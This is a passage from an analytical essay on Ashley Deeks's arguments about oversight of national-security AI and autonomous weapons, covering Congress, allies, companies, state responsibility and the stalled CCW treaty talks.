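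The first criticism can be partly answered. A president can approve a system and the conditions for its use without approving every output, just as a president can approve a covert programme without approving each meeting with an agent. Software that changes is a harder case. If a contractor retrains the program in March, the system the president approved in January may no longer exist, and the law would have to specify how large a change requires a new signature. Patel's doubt about expertise is also harder to answer. Deeks shares it, and in her 2020 article she urged legislatures to build their technical knowledge.

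Other proposals for Congress would regulate the human role itself. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, calls for a legal minimum of human involvement, and the Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the Pentagon's human-judgment standard into statute. Deeks's scheme instead concerns who approves a system and who is told about it. The two kinds of law would work better together, because a minimum is easy to ignore if nobody can check compliance, and Congress has little to enforce when it is notified of a reckless system that breaks no law.

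Congress seems unlikely to pass any of it. Rozenshtein suggested that fear of falling behind China would outweigh concern about the occasional bombing of a village, and Deeks told him he might well be right. In her 2026 lecture she predicted more small steps unless a major crisis forced a larger one.

### Allies, agency lawyers and companies

Because Congress may not act, Deeks also looks to people who can sometimes see into the outer box. Close allies share intelligence and fight alongside American forces, so they can ask how a system works and withhold cooperation if they dislike the answer. Their usefulness as a check depends on whether the United States needs them for the operation. Agency lawyers and inspectors general are closer to the decisions, but they work for the branch they are supposed to check. Patel wants Congress to guarantee staffing for their offices and have them report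 to its committees.

Deeks counts technology companies, which know the software best, among the possible checks on the agencies. But she also warns in her book that they may mislead the government about their training data or how well their systems work. Patel thought the companies were unlikely to restrain the agencies, because they were lobbying for more AI in national security and against regulation.

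In early 2026 the Pentagon, which used Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks, wanted the company to permit every lawful use of them. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim, and neither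 settled whether the government may penalise a supplier for refusing to permit certain uses of its products.

Anthropic had been an eager supplier, so its refusal counts against Patel's view of what companies are willing to do. It does less to show that they can restrain a government. The Pentagon had other suppliers to turn to, and the penalty gave those suppliers a reason not to follow Anthropic's example. The quarrel did expose a contract term that might otherwise have stayed private, and Congress could ask about it. But a company that refuses a use in advance gives nobody a way to investigate a strike afterwards, and it can change its terms whenever it likes. (Rozenshtein, who questioned Deeks in 2025 as a law professor, has since joined Anthropic's staff.)

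### What one state owes another

People in other countries who are affected by the United States' use of force do not elect Congress. Many international lawyers want international law to close what they call the responsibility gap. A war crime conviction generally requires proof of intent or something close to it, so when a weapon does something that none of its makers or users intended, there may be nobody to convict.

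The accountability gap is narrower for governments. Deeks and colleagues argued that a state is responsible for its algorithms as it is for its soldiers, and cannot avoid responsibility by saying it could not foresee what the software would do. On that reasoning, Russia would be responsible for the Zaporizhzhia drone whether a person or a program picked the propane tank. Some lawyers conclude that autonomous weapons create no special problem for state responsibility. They attribute the difficulty to an older uncertainty about when the law excuses an honest mistake.

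Deeks addressed that uncertainty in a policy brief for an Australian project on AI and decisions to go to war. Erskine collected the brief in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*. An automatic system may use force wrongly because its makers trained it badly, an enemy corrupted its data, or it encountered another automatic system. Deeks thinks the state that used the system has probably broken the law unless the state made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or has another recognised excuse.

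In one of Deeks's examples, country A's underwater drones approach country B's and study them with sonar. B's drones jam the sonar, A's drones treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and B's drones sink them. Each country had tested its own drones, but neither had expected them to meet the other's. Deeks argues that both governments acted unreasonably, because so many states now use such drones that an encounter was foreseeable. She suggests that the same incident in 2015 might have been considered an unforeseeable accident.

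Other scholars would make states strictly liable for serious violations, however careful they had been, but governments have not accepted this. Deeks's reasonableness test is more acceptable to governments than strict liability, but harder for victims to use. She would put the burden of proof on the state whose machine fired, which would have to show how it trained and tested the system. Armies keep those records secret, so the outer box would again hide the evidence, this time from a foreign government, which in most cases cannot take the dispute to an international court.

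She therefore advises the Australian military largely on what it can do beforehand. It should write contracts that let it see a supplier's training data, and test its systems with those of close allies, both as partners and as opponents. Senior leaders should give clear instructions on whether anyone may delegate force to a machine, and by what standard. After an error, the military should investigate openly, perhaps in the way armies review civilian casualties. She also advises against replacing people with machines that are no more accurate, because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily. Estonia might accept an apology for a conscript who panicked, but a robot that fired as programmed would be harder to excuse.

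## Why Deeks doubts that states will agree on a treaty

The Australian military could follow all of Deeks's advice under existing law, but many governments want new law. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. States add a protocol to it when they agree to ban or restrict a kind of weapon. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

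A group of government experts does the detailed work. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts were to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair revised the draft from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

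Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules. One would ban weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for instance because their effects are unpredictable. The other would allow the rest under conditions, such as limits on where they operate, for how long and against what kinds of target. The ICRC (2026), which published a working paper in August on what a binding treaty should contain, has argued since 2021 for also banning autonomous weapons that target people. Its proposal would let navies keep the Phalanx but would ban autonomous drones that hunt infantry.

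The United States would rather leave controls to individual states acting under existing law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). It argues that distinction, proportionality and precautions already bind anyone who uses any weapon, so an army that can't respect them with a particular machine may not use it. Supporters of a treaty reply that governments disagree about how much an attacker may leave to software after launch, and that these duties don't settle this. Britain has also relied on existing law. Russia and Israel opposed any timetable for binding rules. In 2022 China proposed banning only lethal machines that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started, and few armies would want such machines. But 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, asked in October 2026 for 25 days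 of negotiations in 2027, ending in a draft protocol.

### The nuclear comparison

In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, a paper for Lawfare, Deeks (2023) called approaches based on a comparison with nuclear arms control "deeply flawed". People who are hopeful about a treaty often make this comparison. They argue that if the United States and the Soviet Union could limit their most destructive weapons during the Cold War, today's powers can limit autonomous ones.

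In her 2025 interview with Rozenshtein, Deeks also contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which are hard to make, are built by governments, have few civilian uses and are "things you can count". Private companies develop much of AI, anyone can copy a program, and software that recognises a lorry for a delivery firm is similar to software that recognises a tank. In 2023 she said that the danger from AI seems less tangible than a nuclear war, and that the leading AI states don't see themselves as equals in the way the superpowers did. She sees deep mistrust among the countries that have or want these tools as an underlying problem.

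Her point about civilian uses is weaker than it looks. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of how technology affects arms control, notes that every modern agreement has limited something with a civilian use, from rockets to ships. Inspectors can still do their work if they can tell the military version from the civilian one without seeing too much else. This is hard with software. An inspector can measure a battleship from the dock, but would have to examine a drone's code to learn whether it can choose its own targets, and that code would show a rival how to fool the drone. The owner could also change the code the day after the inspection. One function determined whether South Korea's border guns could fire by themselves, so an inspector would have learned very little from counting them.

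Mistrust alone doesn't explain much either. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other when they signed their first limits on missiles in 1972. They kept their warhead designs secret too, but each could photograph the other's silos from space. Deeks is right that rivals who can't check each other's software have nothing comparable to rely on. A War on the Rocks article on verifying limits on AI also supports her point about equality. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other, whereas a country that hopes to win a lasting monopoly on AI has less reason to stop.

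Baker (2023) is more hopeful about verification. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, he examined how states checked compliance with three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with enough preparation, they could do similar checks on the training of large AI models. Such training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than a program. But the computer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia cost a few hundred dollars, and inspecting data centres would not have found it.

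AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* criticizes the nuclear model for a different reason, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the nuclear comparison draws too much attention to weapons. This objection is stronger against a nuclear-style agency for all AI, which Sam Altman of OpenAI has supported, than against a treaty on one kind of weapon.

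The largest gap in Deeks's argument is that Cold War nuclear treaties capped arsenals, whereas the Geneva proposals are mostly about how armies may use weapons. To enforce a cap, each side had to know how many missiles the other had. The laws of war have never depended on that kind of inspection. Nobody examines an air force's computers before a war to check that it will respect proportionality, and the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors. The nuclear comparison is therefore a strong reason to doubt that states will agree to cap autonomous weapons, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they will agree on rules for using them. Such rules would be easier to agree on, though states could also break them more easily without anyone noticing.

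### The cyber comparison

Deeks thinks hostile cyber operations, in which one state hacks another to spy on it or do damage, are a better guide to whether states will agree on a treaty. As with autonomous weapons, the tools rely on software, governments hide them, private companies have much of the expertise, and the most capable states would lose most from a ban.

Diplomacy on cyberspace has moved slowly. A UN expert group agreed in 2013 that international law applies there and added eleven voluntary norms in 2015, but the next group broke up in 2017 without a report. Meanwhile governments, alone or with allies, published their views of the law, imposed sanctions and brought criminal charges, as the United States did against five Chinese officers in 2014. Deeks described the progress to Rozenshtein as "pretty modest and pretty non-linear", and expected governments to use the same methods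 on AI. She thought groups like NATO or the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) would work out the more specific norms in private, on matters such as testing and approval by senior officials.

Weapons differ from hacking in ways that could help a treaty. A drone strike leaves bodies and wreckage, which the public cares about more than a stolen password. Governments also have an everyday reason to keep hacking, because much of it is espionage, which international law barely restricts, whereas detailed law already governs the killing of civilians. But wreckage doesn't always reveal who chose the target. The experts who examined Russian drones in Ukraine could read the code because it wasn't encrypted, and a more careful army would encrypt it.

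The two sets of talks also have different opponents. Russia has long asked for a binding treaty on state behaviour in cyberspace, and Western governments have resisted it. Russia leads the resistance to a treaty on autonomous weapons, while several large Western states want one. States did adopt a UN convention on cybercrime in December 2024, so binding agreement on software is possible. But the convention deals with criminals and largely leaves governments' own hacking alone, so it barely weakens Deeks's argument.

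Deeks says that a major crisis might produce an agreement on autonomous weapons. The cyber record, her preferred comparison, offers little reason to expect one and, if anything, justifies more pessimism than hers. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Washington and its allies blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did damage that a White House estimate put at about $10 billion. Sanctions and indictments followed, but no treaty did.

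### Five forecasts and what happened to them

In January 2023 Deeks drew five forecasts from the cyber record, in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead* post:

1. A binding global agreement with new rules on autonomous weapons will be out of reach unless there is a major crisis.
2. States may reach basic agreement on how existing international law applies, though they will argue about it.
3. Close allies can usefully limit some uses, at least among themselves.
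4. The United States, Russia and China might agree not to deploy autonomous tools in very narrow areas, such as nuclear command and control.
5. Governments will do most of the work of setting expectations alone, through statements and indictments.

The General Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons do not show that states will agree on a treaty, because the votes are not binding and a government may want more talks without wanting a treaty. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and the United States voted in favour. The United States joined the opponents when the Assembly's disarmament committee took up the subject again in November 2025. The most recent resolution had the support of 163 states in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution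 on autonomous weapons*. By the middle of the CCW's Review Conference a month later, only 98 states backed binding rules, according to the same group's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

That conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports the outcome in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but his account matches those of the news agencies.

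Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday somebody proposed a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone understood. At about two on Saturday morning the majority offered to negotiate only "an instrument", without specifying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three the draft contained neither. The conference ended just before five with a mandate to "elaborate" by consensus an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to the Guardian account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The work is to last until 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu,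 the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty.

Deeks's main forecast has held for nearly four years, but it is much less clear that it held for her reasons. The forum needs consensus, so one government can block a treaty. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, a position that would have blocked a treaty on any weapon. Because Russia refused, the United States never had to show whether it would have accepted the word "negotiate". The same forum also banned blinding lasers without waiting for a crisis, although those were a narrow class of weapon that armies could easily do without.

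Deeks was right about existing law, but the forecast was a safe one because the CCW experts had already affirmed in 2019 that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons. On September 5, 2026, nearly 130 countries went a little further and agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, AFP reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). American and Russian opposition had made diplomats doubt the day before that there would be any agreement, according to Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026).

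According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Washington Post found that US and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards from the text on the last day, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. They also cut requirements that the systems work predictably and reliably and that users consider ethics, according to Tan's Xinhua summary of the Post's report, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). In the same summary, Tan reports that each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session and that small delegations couldn't keep up with the changes.

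Deeks's forecast about close allies is hard to check because she expects the useful work to happen in private. The public evidence is mixed. In February 2023 the United States launched a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which dozens of countries endorsed. But the allies have split over a treaty. France, Germany and Italy asked for negotiations, which the United States opposed, and Britain stayed out of their group. The allies could still agree on practical matters such as how to test a drone.

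In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is about half of what Deeks thought possible. Russia was not part of it, and the statement provides no way to check compliance. It also covers only the decision to launch, not the software that might warn a president of incoming missiles, so a leader could honour the statement and still act on little more than a program's estimate.

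American behaviour best fits Deeks's forecast that states will act alone. Tan notes that several of the provisions American diplomats helped to cut in September resemble ones in the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09. The United States was evidently willing to impose such requirements on itself in a document it could rewrite, and was then rewriting, but not to accept them in an international text. Deeks also expected indictments, based on the cyber record, but no government seems to have charged anyone with misusing an autonomous weapon.

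In her March 2026 lecture at Carnegie Mellon, Handrinos reports, Deeks again doubted that international agreements would succeed, because limits would be hard to enforce. She again cited the cyber record.

### Treaties made without consensus

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the September text left out much of the progress made but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged states during the Review Conference to act at once. Neither organisation's case depends on the nuclear comparison. Campaigners have a better precedent in treaties that most states made after a consensus forum failed to reach agreement. Løvold likewise concludes from the November conference that states serious about the problem must now go elsewhere.

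States could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines. In 1996 parties to the CCW agreed only to restrict the mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Another group of governments did much the same for cluster munitions in 2008. States could also use the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty at a conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The votes on autonomous weapons suggest that a treaty on them could pass the same way.

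Such a treaty would refute Deeks only if it counted as global. She forecast that no *binding global agreement* would come without a crisis, and a treaty among a hundred states that leaves out the United States and Russia would hardly be global. The mine ban did influence countries that never joined, as supporters would point out, because mines became embarrassing to sell and use, but that influence has limits. Washington sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and the following year Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave the mine treaty. Mines were also a cheap old weapon that rich armies could largely replace, whereas those armies now expect to depend on autonomous drones.

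Deeks hopes that close allies will act as a check on American secrecy, and a treaty could strengthen that check even if the great powers did not join. If a treaty bound France, Germany and Italy to rules on autonomous weapons, their lawyers would have to ask how an American system picks its targets before their forces could fight beside it. They could ask now, but a treaty would make it much harder for them to drop the question.

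### Whether Ukraine is the crisis

Deeks thinks a treaty is possible after a major crisis, but she doesn't define such a crisis in her post. The war in Ukraine is the obvious candidate, where the Zaporizhzhia drone reportedly selected its own target before it killed three people. The strike came four months before the Review Conference, and the country that sent the drone was the one that refused the word "negotiate". Activists told the Associated Press that such weapons had struck in some conflict zones but that no army had yet used them widely. Even if the reported killings count as a major crisis, they did not change the positions of the governments able to block an agreement.

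There are good reasons why they did not. Ordinary missiles and piloted drones kill far more Ukrainian civilians than autonomous drones do, and civilians can't tell by looking whether a drone picks its own target. The war has also made autonomy more attractive to both armies, because jamming the link to a pilot doesn't stop a drone that no longer needs one. A long war may therefore strengthen the case for a treaty while making the great powers less interested in it.

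The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, made the leaders of both superpowers fear for their own safety, and within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. The nearest equivalent for autonomous weapons would be something like the two robots on the Estonian border, if the shooting spread and neither government could stop it for some hours. The mine ban came about without such a scare. Thousands of farmers and children lost limbs over many years, and eventually enough governments were ashamed of this to act without the great powers. Deaths like those in Zaporizhzhia could lead to a treaty of that kind long before they changed the minds of Russia's leaders.
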